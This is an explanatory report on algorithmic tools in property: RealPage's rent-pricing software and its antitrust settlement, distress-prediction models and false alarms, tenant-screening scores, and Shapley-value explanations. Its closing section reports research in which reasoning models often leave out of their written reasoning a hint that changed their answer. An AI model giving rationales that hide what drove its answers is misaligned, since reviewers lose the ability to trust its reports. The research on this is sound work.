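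RealPage trained AIRM's models on millions of leases and applications from competing landlords, and retrained them three or four times a year. Each night the program forecast how many flats of each type in a building would fall vacant and how many people would apply for them. If leasing was ahead of or behind the forecast, it recommended a new rent, with the size of the change based on an estimate of how demand responds to price. Even when leasing was on track, it recommended a change if competitors' rents had moved.

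The program also used the competitors' rents to set a range for each type of flat. It could recommend a rent above the range but not below it. If similar flats nearby rented for $1,800 to $2,300, it might recommend $2,350 but never $1,750, no matter how many flats were empty.

According to the complaint, a landlord objected in 2023 that AIRM was recommending rent increases for a building with too many vacancies while similar buildings were cutting rents. The complaint also describes another client who asked why RealPage had matched its building with others more than 100 miles away when there were good matches within five miles. RealPage replied that without the distant buildings, the client's building would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for AIRM to recommend increases.

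Once a manager had set the rent for a type of flat, the program priced each unit and lease length. If many leases were due to end in the same month, it raised the price of new leases ending then, so that the landlord would not have too many flats to fill at once. It did not lower prices for months when few leases would end. For landlords who used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this step also drew on competitors' data. Even if a manager at one of these landlords overrode every recommended rent, competitors' private information would still affect what her tenants paid.

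### Auto-accept and the effort of refusing

Each morning a property manager could accept a recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different figure. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage made accepting much easier than the alternatives. The manager could accept all the recommendations at once, but had to refuse them one by one and give a business reason each time. The reason had to be something the model could not account for, such as building work, and not just a preference for another price.

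When a property manager wanted to depart from the software's recommended rent, a RealPage pricing adviser read her written reasons. If he disagreed, he took the matter to her regional manager, who was usually her boss. Landlords who used the advisers also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth, not occupancy. A manager who wanted to cut a rent to fill a flat therefore had to justify it in writing, possibly to her boss, even though occupancy was not the official measure of success.

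Auto-accept removed the morning decision by putting recommendations into effect without anyone's approval, as long as the change stayed within certain limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, or $160 a week on a $2,000 flat, though landlords could change them or switch the feature off. If the program recommended the maximum increase every week, the asking rent could rise 36% in four weeks without anyone approving it. That is an extreme case, but small rent changes can add up, just as small trades can.

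With partial auto-accept, a recommendation that exceeded the daily limit took effect up to the limit. If the limit was 4% and the program recommended a 5% increase, the rent rose by 4% without anyone approving it. An unusually large recommendation is a natural point to require human approval, because it may mean that the data are wrong or the market has changed.

RealPage's internal guidance told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client started. Advisers encouraged reluctant landlords to turn it on with limits of 0%, at which it accepted no changes, and then only had to persuade them to widen the limits. One training document described the aim as building enough trust that clients would eventually accept all recommendations. If the allegations are right, RealPage planned the kind of drift into looser oversight that the CFA Institute post warned about.

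Managers still often rejected the software's recommendations. From January 2017 to June 2023, the average acceptance rate for new leases was between 40% and 50%, with acceptance defined as a final rent within 1% of the recommendation. According to the complaint, this rate understates the software's influence, because nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%.

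These wider bands are weaker evidence of the software's influence than they seem, because a rent can fall within them even when the manager rejected the recommendation. If the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent to $2,040 and the manager leaves it at $2,000, the rent is still within 2% of the recommendation. To measure the software's influence, researchers would have to know what managers would have charged without seeing its recommendation.

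### Did the software raise rents?

RealPage denied wrongdoing. It said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, that the software could recommend lower rents as well as higher ones, and that a housing shortage was the real cause of high rents. The economic case for such software is reasonable. A landlord loses $2,000 for each month that a $2,000-a-month flat stands empty, while a $100 monthly discount costs $1,200 over a year. A landlord who notices weak demand quickly may do better by cutting the rent, and a tenant gets a cheaper home sooner.

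Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found support for both sides. They combined data on which buildings had adopted pricing software with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software responded more to the market, which fits the case for better pricing. They charged more than other buildings in booms, and in downturns they charged less and filled more of their flats.

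The two economists then found that the users' rents looked more like those of landlords who take one another's profit into account than those of landlords who each maximise their own. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of a flat in a building with the software.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers produced a larger estimate in December 2024. It applied an economic model of landlords' pricing to the share of flats in each metropolitan area that used the software. It estimated that tenants in buildings using the software paid an average of $70 a month extra per flat, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. These figures imply that about 4.5 million flats were affected. The Council thought the total was probably too low, but the administration it belonged to was suing RealPage at the time.

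Neither estimate comes from an experiment. Landlords chose whether to use the software, and those who did may have owned newer buildings or managed them more aggressively. Both estimates also depend on assumptions about what rents would have been if users had competed fully. Calder-Wang and Kim's test is decent evidence that the software reduced competition, but the gap between $25 and $70 shows how uncertain the amount is.

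Software could in theory learn to coordinate prices without shared data, as researchers have suggested for trading programs. The simpler allegation against RealPage was that landlords gave private data to a common supplier, knowing that it would help to price their competitors' flats.

### What the settlement changed

RealPage and the federal government announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. It included no financial penalty (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025), and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case against the company was still active.

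The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) addresses most of the features described above.

| What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Nightly recommendations used competitors' private data | With narrow exceptions, only the owner's own data and public data |
| Models learned from competitors' recent leases | Training data from other owners must be at least 12 months old and not from leases still in effect |
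| Auto-accept came with default limits | Each user must set the limits |
| Rents could go above the competitors' range but not below it | Users must be able to let recommendations fall as far below the range as they rise above it |
| RealPage made refusals difficult | RealPage may not prohibit, discourage or impede them |

The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four. A monitor will check compliance for the first three years and possibly for up to 18 more months, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage must also let the government inspect its code, so someone could check the price rules directly.

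Law firms advising other companies took the distinction between live data and training data as the main lesson. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* also advised suppliers to design features that support clients' decisions rather than replace them. But the settlement doesn't oblige landlords to review recommendations. A landlord can still switch on auto-accept, set very wide limits and never look at a recommendation. The settlement protects a manager's freedom to reject one, but her employer still decides whether to give her the time or a reason to do so.

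Critics thought the settlement was too weak. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, called it a "sham settlement" in Common Dreams and argued that landlords can fix prices with public data too. The government had alleged that recommendations raise market rents even when landlords don't accept them, and the American Antitrust Institute, or AAI (2026), asked how limits on the software's features would prevent this.

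A manager who would have charged $1,950 in rent might see a recommendation of $2,100 and settle on $2,050. She has refused the recommendation, but the tenant still pays $100 more, and other landlords' software can use her advertised rent. Making refusals easier would not fully solve that problem. The government received eight public comments and kept the terms, according to the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026).

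### Landlords, tenants and state laws

The government also pursued the landlords. On 2 March 2026, a judge approved its settlement with Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). LivCor separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

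The government's settlement with Pinnacle, a large apartment manager, filed on 4 September 2026, is stricter than RealPage's in some ways. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Pinnacle may not use an outside supplier's algorithm that has learned from other companies' data, however old, or one that sets a minimum rent based on competitors' rents. It also may not use one that pools data from different owners whose buildings it manages. Pinnacle therefore can't use the products trained on old data from many landlords that RealPage can still sell.

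Tenants also sued, and on 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settlements cover people who rented a flat in a building licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The landlords deny wrongdoing. The sum is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated tenants had overpaid in 2023 alone, although settlements normally reflect the risk of losing at trial as well as the harm.

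Reports differ on whether the settlement ends the tenants' case. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, described the case as settled. But the court order she quoted dismisses the claims only against the defendants that settled. The Swedish news site Realtid reported in *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* that these were 41 property companies and that the case against RealPage continues.

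Some states have gone further than the federal settlement. In October 2025 New York passed a law against rent-setting software that coordinates prices among landlords, including software that relies on public data. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to pricing algorithms in any industry. It also forbids coercing a business into adopting a recommended price, so a supplier that puts too much pressure on a manager not to override its software could now break state law.

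## What happens when a system wrongly signals distress?

Owners and lenders also use software to predict distress, for example when a tenant is about to stop paying or a borrower won't be able to refinance. A false alarm can lead an owner to sell a sound building or a lender to cut off a healthy company. A missed case leaves them with a loss they might have reduced. Distress is rare in normal times, so even a fairly accurate model usually raises more false alarms than correct ones.

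### What the systems predict

Developers train a distress model on past cases. Each case has inputs, such as a borrower's income and debts, and a label that records whether distress followed. The model turns a new case's inputs into a score, often a probability, and a score above a threshold triggers an alert.

| Subject | Typical inputs | What may count as distress |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Profits, debts, cash, share price | Bankruptcy within a year |
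| Borrower with a property loan | Arrears, debt-service cover, size of the loan relative to the property's value, date the loan falls due | A payment more than 90 days late |
| Tenant | Rent arrears, credit history, income | Missed rent or eviction |
| Building | Vacancy, lease expiries, local rents and prices | Income too low to cover the loan payments |

Debt-service cover is a building's income after costs divided by its loan payments. A building with $1.2 million a year in income after costs and $1 million a year in loan payments has cover of 1.2. If a tenant paying $300,000 a year leaves, cover drops to 0.9 and the owner has to find $100,000 a year elsewhere. Arrears appear only after the owner runs short of money, but the shortfall can be foreseen a year or two ahead from the lease's expiry date.

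The definition of distress can change the results a good deal. *Determinants of Pandemic-era CRE Distress* (Glancy and Kurtzman, 2025) studied US commercial real estate (CRE) loans in 2023. It counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower was behind on payments, had kept paying but missed the final repayment date, or had lost the property. By this definition, the delinquency rate was about three percentage points higher for loans packaged into securities than for loans held by large banks. With a narrower definition, the gap was one percentage point.

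Whether a loan is recorded as a default also depends on what the lender does. Glancy (2026) found in *Pretend or Amend?* that large banks extended about half of the commercial property loans that came due between 2023 and 2025. An extension prevents a default on that date, so a model trained on these records partly learns which borrowers banks chose to accommodate. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani and Prazad argued that banks extended bad loans to avoid writing them off. If so, the records omit real distress. Glancy disputes this because banks demanded more repayment from weak borrowers after 2022 and the extended loans performed well afterwards. His evidence seems stronger for large banks as a group, but it doesn't rule out the practice at some of them.

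### From five ratios to machine learning

The best-known early model is the Z-score, which the economist Edward Altman published in 1968. It combines five ratios with fixed weights:

Z = 1.2A + 1.4B + 3.3C + 0.6D + 1.0E

A is working capital, B is retained earnings, C is earnings before interest and tax, and E is sales, each divided by total assets. D is the market value of the company's shares divided by its total liabilities. Altman treated a score below 1.81 as a sign of likely bankruptcy and a score above 2.99 as safe. For example, a company with A = 0.10, B = 0.20, C = 0.08, D = 1.2 and E = 1.1 scores 2.48, between the two thresholds. If its share price halves, the score falls to 2.12 even if its accounts don't change.

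Altman fitted the formula to 33 manufacturers that had gone bankrupt and 33 that had not. Using accounts from a year before bankruptcy, it correctly classified 31 of the bankrupt companies and 32 of the others.

A hazard model estimates the chance that a company fails this year, given that it has survived so far. Tyler Shumway argued for such models in 2001, using data from every year of each company's life, including the healthy years before a failure. The estimate can change as the company ages or its share price moves. If the yearly chance stays at 3%, the chance of failing within three years is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%.

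Machine learning can find combinations of inputs that these formulas miss. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026) used the accounts of 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian companies from 2015 to 2024 to predict bankruptcy a year ahead. The best model, which combined many decision trees, had a balanced accuracy of 90%, meaning the average of the share of failing companies it flagged and the share of healthy ones it cleared. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had 55%, and guessing would give 50%. The gap may partly reflect how they set up the logistic regression, because its result is surprisingly poor and an earlier study of Italian companies that they cite found only a moderate gain from machine learning.

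Only 1.4% of the companies' yearly records preceded a bankruptcy. If the best model flagged 90% of these and cleared 90% of the rest, about 11% of its alerts would be correct. The test companies were not in the training data, but their records came from the same years, so the test can't show how well the model would perform in the next recession.

Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default*, trained a neural network on 91,767 US commercial mortgages and tested it on later data, from July 2012 to June 2016.

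| Actual state of the loan | Share misclassified by the neural network |
|---|---|
| Up to date, or less than 30 days late | 1% |
| 30–60 days late | 100% |
| 60–90 days late | 100% |
| 90–120 days late | 17% |
| More than 120 days late | 7% |
| All loans, including those past their final repayment date | 3% |

The overall error of 3% is less impressive than it looks because most loans were up to date. The network treated loans one or two months late as if nothing were wrong, although that is when a lender has the most time to act. Its inputs also included the losses and proceeds from selling repossessed properties, so for some loans it was detecting a default that had already happened. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did about as well on loans more than 120 days late.

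Bandyopadhyay studied why borrowers default. Where the loan exceeded the building's value, default rates rose with the building's income, which suggests that some owners could pay but chose to default. If so, the right response to an alert depends on the owner's motive. Temporary relief may save an owner who is short of cash, but one who has decided to give up the building may just use the relief to collect a few more months of rent.

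### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose an investor owns 1,000 buildings, 20 of which will become distressed in the next year. A model flags 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Will become distressed | Will stay sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are right. The model is still informative, because an alert raises the chance of distress from 2% to 14%. The model flags 80% of distressed buildings and 10% of sound ones, so an alert multiplies the odds of distress by eight, from 1:49 to 8:49. Distress remains unlikely even after an alert because the starting odds are so low.

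In Altman's sample, 31 of the 32 companies that the Z-score flagged (97%) had gone bankrupt, but so had half of the whole sample. If only 2% of companies went bankrupt and the error rates stayed the same, about 39% of alerts would be right.

Whether to act on an alert depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose selling a building quickly costs the investor $2 million in fees and a lower price, while holding one that becomes distressed costs $6 million. If *p* is the probability of distress, holding the building costs $6 million × *p* on average. Selling is cheaper only when this exceeds $2 million, so *p* must be above one third. If *p* is 14%, holding costs $840,000 on average, and the alert doesn't justify a sale.

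A distress signal can still easily justify an inspection. Suppose an inspection costs $50,000, and the inspector confirms 14 of the 16 distressed buildings but also wrongly judges 5 of the 98 sound ones to be distressed. The investor sells those 19 buildings.

| Response to the 114 alerts | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 16 × $6m | $96m |
| Sell every building | 114 × $2m | $228m |
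| Inspect every building and sell the 19 that fail | 114 × $0.05m + 19 × $2m + 2 × $6m | $55.7m |

Selling everything costs more than twice as much as having no model. Inspection works here because the inspector adds information. If she only rereads the data behind the alert, she has little basis for telling the 16 real cases from the 98 false alarms.

### When distress becomes more common

In a downturn, the base rate might rise to 10%. The same model then produces 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are correct, which is above the 33% threshold. Selling all 170 flagged buildings costs $340 million, compared with $480 million for holding them. With these error rates and costs, selling on an alert costs less than holding once the base rate passes about 6%.

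Every investor who uses the model now has a reason to sell, even if neither the model nor any building has changed. If their combined selling raises the cost of a quick sale from $2 million to $3 million, the threshold rises to 50%, and selling no longer pays at 47%. An investor who assumes other owners will hold their buildings can therefore make the wrong decision even with a correct probability.

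The 47% figure also depends on the model's error rates staying the same, but a downturn makes many sound buildings look weak. If the model wrongly flags 20% of sound buildings instead of 10%, there are 180 false alarms and only 31% of alerts are right, again too few to justify a sale. Investors rarely know either figure until the downturn is over. Inspecting first is still cheaper than selling everything, and with the same inspector it would cost about $220 million in the original 10% case.

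### Missed cases and late data

The model in the example misses 4 of the 20 distressed buildings, which costs the investor $24 million. Suppose a lower alert threshold lets the model catch 19 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 30% of the sound buildings. The investor then has to inspect 313 buildings instead of 114, which costs about $10 million more. The inspector would also condemn about ten more sound buildings, at $2 million each. Catching the three extra distressed buildings would save at most $12 million.

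Systems miss some cases of distress because their data are late. A company may publish its annual accounts months after the year ends, and an owner may have a building valued only once a year. A shop can lose its biggest customer in February and still look healthy in the December accounts that a model uses in June. Rent payments are more current, but a tenant may keep paying rent while falling behind on other bills.

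A model's input figures can also be wrong from the start. Bandyopadhyay cites research finding that lenders systematically overstated the income of buildings securing US commercial mortgages made after 2010, and that larger overstatements predicted more distress. A model that uses these figures uncorrected will rate some of the weakest loans as safe.

Developers can also make a warning look earlier than it is by including inputs that reveal trouble already under way. For example, Fabbretti and colleagues included whether a company was already in a court-supervised arrangement with its creditors, which would worry most lenders even without a software warning.

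### What forbearance did to the records

During the pandemic, many lenders let borrowers pause or reduce their payments, a practice known as forbearance. US unemployment reached almost 15% in the second quarter of 2020, and in the past that would have meant many more mortgage defaults. But Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that delinquency rates fell from 3% to 1.8%. They called the expected defaults that did not occur "missing defaults" and suggested that forbearance could account for them.

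Some of these borrowers recovered because they had time to find work, but others only looked healthy in the records. According to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021), about 8% of the mortgage borrowers who entered forbearance were already behind on their payments, and lenders then reported the vast majority of them as up to date. A model trained on this period could learn that losing a job rarely leads to default, which may be true only while lenders offer relief.

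The pause affected student loans for longer. Liberty Street Economics (2025), a blog of the New York Fed, reported that the delinquency rate jumped from below 1% to nearly 8% when the government resumed reporting missed payments. Forbearance had also raised the credit scores of borrowers who were already delinquent, and the blog estimated that the scores of more than nine million people would drop significantly in the first half of 2025. Lenders and landlords use these scores in their models, so for several years the models rated some applicants too favourably. They may then have marked applicants down too sharply when millions of old missed payments appeared at once. By early 2026, just over 10% of student-loan balances were past due, close to the level before the pandemic (Liberty Street Economics, *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause*, 2026).

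Dropping the pandemic years from the training data would avoid the distorted labels, but it would also remove one of the few recent shocks a model could learn from. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring (2026)* keeps loans made in 2020 and 2021 as a separate test and makes no assumption about which way the labels are distorted. That seems sensible, because forbearance can both hide distress and prevent it.

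### Drift after conditions change

A model can also become less accurate because the world has changed since its training, which developers call drift. Changes in interest rates are an obvious cause in property. Suppose a building earns $1 million a year and has a $12 million interest-only loan at 4%. The interest is $480,000, so debt-service cover is 2.1. If the owner has to refinance at 7% when the loan falls due, the interest rises to $840,000 and cover falls to 1.2. A new lender that requires cover of 1.25 would lend only about $11.4 million, and the owner, who may never have missed a payment, would have to find the other $600,000 or so.

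Glancy and Kurtzman found that, among loans outstanding at the end of 2022, after rates had risen sharply, those due in 2023 were about 12 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than the rest. For office loans, the difference was nearly 20 points. A model trained when refinancing was easy would probably have given the repayment date too little weight.

Drift can make a model's predicted probabilities less accurate while leaving its ranking of borrowers almost unchanged. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained models on 2013 loans from the American online lender LendingClub and tested them on its 2016 loans. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities of default were too low,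 and the data weren't enough to determine why.

Someone who checks only the ranking would miss this error, which can reverse a decision. If the odds of default rose in the same proportion for everyone, a borrower with a predicted risk of 25% had a true risk of about 35%. With the costs in the property example, holding would be the better choice at the predicted risk, but selling would be better at the true risk. Shoeibi and colleagues found that shifting all the predictions by one constant removed most of the error. But they chose the constant using the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would not know until the loans had run for some time.

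Regular retraining also helps. *PDx (2025)*, a study of digital lending, compared a regularly updated model with an unchanged one. For small-business loans, by the twelfth round the updated model captured 9.8% more defaults among the riskiest 30% of borrowers. But retraining can't prepare a model for a sudden shock. Bandyopadhyay's network kept its accuracy through September 2020 when he trained it on data up to November 2019, but did markedly worse when the data ran to February 2020. He attributes the drop to an unforeseen shock, though the pandemic was even less foreseeable in November. The result may instead mean that performance in a crisis depends heavily on where the training data end.

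### Alerts that cause distress

A lender that receives an alert may refuse new credit, raise the interest rate or demand early repayment. Any of these can push a sound borrower into default, and the default then makes the alert look correct.

Glancy's model of loan extensions shows how this could happen, although he did not study alerts. In the model, an owner can raise only a limited amount of outside money when a loan falls due. Suppose she owes $10 million at 6%, her building earns $700,000 a year, and she can raise another $500,000. After paying $600,000 in interest, she can repay at most $600,000 of the loan. The bank would normally extend the loan if she repaid $400,000, but an alert makes it demand $1 million. She has to sell the building, and she defaults if no buyer offers enough to clear the debt.

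The building may suffer before that. An owner who expects to lose it soon has little reason to fix the roof, and in Glancy's model she neglects maintenance to take out more cash, which permanently lowers the building's income. Tougher terms can also protect the lender. Loans that banks extended on tougher terms after 2022 performed slightly better than earlier extensions, once Glancy adjusted for the weaker market. But that comparison leaves out loans that were never extended, including any whose owners couldn't meet the terms.

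Forced sales can spread the damage to other owners, because each low price enters the next valuation of a similar building nearby.

These effects also distort the evidence about the model's accuracy. Suppose a lender cuts credit to all 114 flagged borrowers in the earlier example, and this causes 12 of the 98 sound ones to fail. Then 28 alerts would appear correct, raising the model's apparent success rate from 14% to 25%. Retraining the model on those records would lead it to flag more borrowers of the same kind. Helpful responses cause the opposite error. If the lender uses the alerts to rescue 8 of the 16 distressed borrowers, only 7% of the alerts will appear correct, even though the system worked as the lender intended.

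A lender could separate the model's accuracy from the effects of acting on its alerts by choosing some flagged borrowers at random and treating them as if there had been no alert. The lender may take some avoidable losses as a result. If it usually responds to alerts by cutting credit, this would also spare some wrongly flagged borrowers from a harmful cut.

### When the alert is about a tenant

A tenant-screening score is a distress signal about a rental applicant. It estimates how likely she is to miss rent or break a lease, and a low score can keep her from getting the flat.

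In May 2022, Mary Louis and other plaintiffs sued SafeRent Solutions, an American company that sells tenant-screening scores to landlords. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case page by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, the score ignored housing vouchers, which public authorities use to pay part of a tenant's rent directly to the landlord. On average, a voucher covers more than 73% of the rent. At that rate, a tenant in a $2,000 flat would pay at most $540 a month, but a score that ignores the voucher can treat her as a risk for the full $2,000.

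The plaintiffs also objected to the use of credit history, which includes debts unrelated to rent. In October 2021, the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers, according to Urban Institute figures that Cohen Milstein cites. The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's scores therefore disproportionately shut out Black and Hispanic voucher holders, and that landlords could not adjust a score to account for a voucher.

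SafeRent responded that it sent landlords a report and left the final decision on each applicant to them. The Department of Justice supported the plaintiffs' view that the company could still be liable because its algorithm played a role in access to housing (Fortune, 2024). In July 2023, the judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed. According to Cohen Milstein, the judge found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. A landlord who always follows the score provides no real review, even with the power to override it.

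The case settled for $2.275 million without a trial to test the allegations, and the court approved the settlement on 20 November 2024. It covers, among others, Black and Hispanic voucher holders whom Massachusetts landlords refused because of their SafeRent scores (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *SafeRent Final Approval Order*, 2024). For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers or recommend whether to accept them. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher (Bloomberg Law, *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved*, 2024).

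False alarms about tenants are especially hard to discover. An investor who keeps a flagged building eventually learns whether the alert was right, but a landlord who refuses an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have paid the rent. The company's records then include only accepted applicants. Unless applicants can contest their scores, one landlord after another may rely on a wrong score without anyone noticing.

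### The case for automated warnings

Alerts can greatly improve a search even when 86% of them are wrong. The 114 flagged buildings in the example include 16 distressed ones, while the investor would expect to find about two among 114 buildings chosen at random. Without a model, an analyst who spent half a day on each of the 1,000 buildings would need 500 working days, and the first reviews would be out of date long before the analyst finished.

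Early warning also gives people time for gentler measures, such as the new repayment schedules that the regional bank in the Financial Stability Board's report offered. False alarms matter less with these measures than with credit cuts, because an unnecessary phone call to a healthy business does little harm.

Some independent evidence suggests that models can cover loans that outsiders could not easily examine one by one. Glancy and Kurtzman, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, trained several models on detailed data from large banks, then applied the models to nearly all US commercial property loans, using only each loan's size and the property's type and location. These characteristics explained most of the two-point gap in delinquency between large and small banks. Small banks' low exposure to large office loans alone accounted for about half of the gap. This was useful for a supervisor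 worried that small banks were hiding losses, but the analysis explains past delinquencies and does not test warnings in advance.

Vendors' and consultants' claims are weaker evidence. BCG's *AI-First Companies Win the Future* (2026), a consultancy's guide for property executives, claims that AI detects tenant distress before it has a financial impact, but gives no error rates. It also doesn't compare the software with a manual watchlist, the list of worrying tenants and loans that many property managers already keep. A good manager may hear that a shop is struggling weeks before it misses a payment, and few models receive that information. An owner could use the software and a watchlist side by side for a year and record which identified each troubled tenant first, how many sound tenants each flagged, and how many hours staff spent on those sound tenants.

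## Can a reviewer tell why a system made a recommendation?

A reviewer who receives a distress alert or a surprising valuation usually wants to know what caused it before deciding whether to act. She may be unable to find out because the model is too complex for anyone to follow, even with full access to its code, or because the vendor keeps its workings secret, however simple they are. The system may also give a clear written rationale that doesn't describe what produced the recommendation.

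The remedy depends on which of these problems the reviewer faces. A tougher contract can require a vendor to disclose a formula, but it won't make a model with millions of parameters easier to follow. A misleading rationale is the hardest problem to notice, because the reviewer thinks she already has an explanation.

### Dividing a valuation among its inputs

Analysts often explain complex models with feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint gain among the players in a game. When a model values a building, the inputs are the players, and the gain is the difference between that building's predicted value and the average prediction.

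Suppose a model values an office building at £40 million, and its average valuation is £30 million. The model has two inputs, the location and the remaining length of the lease. The analyst first works out what the model would predict on average if it had only some of these inputs.

| Inputs known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | £30m |
| Location only | £34m |
| Lease only | £32m |
| Both | £40m |

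The location adds £4 million if the analyst reveals it first and £8 million if she reveals it after the lease. Its Shapley value is the average, £6 million. The lease adds £2 million if it comes first and £6 million if it comes second, so its Shapley value is £4 million. The two values add up to £10 million. A long lease is worth more in a good location, and averaging over both orders splits that joint effect evenly.

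For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

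A reviewer can use the result to decide what to check. If lease-reading software has recorded a wrong date, as in the earlier example, a large contribution from the lease is a good reason to open the contract.

### When inputs move together

Attributions become unstable when several inputs carry nearly the same information, as is common in property data. Suppose a model uses a building's income over the past year and the yearly income from its current leases, both after costs. The two figures are equal as long as no tenant comes or goes. Both average £1.5 million in the training data, and both are £2 million for the building under review.

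At least three formulas would fit these data equally well. Each gives £40 million for this building and £30 million for the average building, but their Shapley values differ.

| Formula | Contribution of past income | Contribution of current leases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × past income | +£10m | £0 |
| 10 × past income + 10 × current leases | +£5m | +£5m |
| 30 × past income − 10 × current leases | +£15m | −£5m |

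Retraining on slightly different data could replace one formula with another. The valuations would hardly change, but a reviewer might then read that the building's leases reduce its value by £5 million.

The attributions also depend on how the analyst fills in an input she has withheld. The table assumes that she uses values from other buildings at random. This can create impossible buildings, such as one with £2 million of past income and £800,000 of current leases although no tenant has left, and the model has no training data for those. She could instead fill in a value that fits the input she knows. Either input then gives the full £40 million by itself, so each input is credited with £5 million under all three formulas. This method is more stable, but it credits the current leases with £5 million even under the first formula, which ignores them.

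The three formulas give different valuations once a tenant paying £500,000 a year leaves. Income from current leases falls to £1.5 million, while past income is still £2 million. The first formula still gives £40 million, the second gives £35 million, and the third gives £45 million, so under the third formula losing a tenant raises the building's value. An analyst could discover this in minutes by changing only the current lease income and checking the new valuation.

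### Explaining the model or the market

An attribution describes how the model calculated its valuation, so it can be accurate even when the valuation is wrong. In the first example, the location adds £6 million to the model's estimate, but buyers may value it much less.

An explanation of a model's valuation doesn't predict what would happen if the owner changed the building. Suppose newer buildings tend to have better energy ratings, and a model that has no data on age attributes £3 million of a building's value to its good rating. The owner of an old building might spend £2 million on insulation to get the same rating and expect a £1 million profit. If buyers were paying for newness, the sale price might barely rise. She would need evidence from old buildings that sold before and after such work.

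### Whether a written rationale gives the real reason

A language model can justify a recommendation in ordinary prose, which most reviewers would find easier to read than a list of Shapley values. Many models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for individual chains of thought, counts flawed reasoning as faithful if the model actually used it. An unfaithful rationale is more dangerous when it is well argued, because the reviewer may check every step of an argument that had no effect on the recommendation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists financial decisions as one area where such rationales could lead users to overestimate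 how well they understand a model.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes a way to check whether a model's stated reasons determined its answer. The reviewer changes the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, an agent might recommend selling a company's bonds and give as its reason that the company has to repay £50 million next year. The reviewer runs the case again with the repayment due in ten years. If the agent still recommends selling, the upcoming repayment probably wasn't decisive.

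In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reviewer reading the reasoning would have seen an argument about the question but no mention of the hint.

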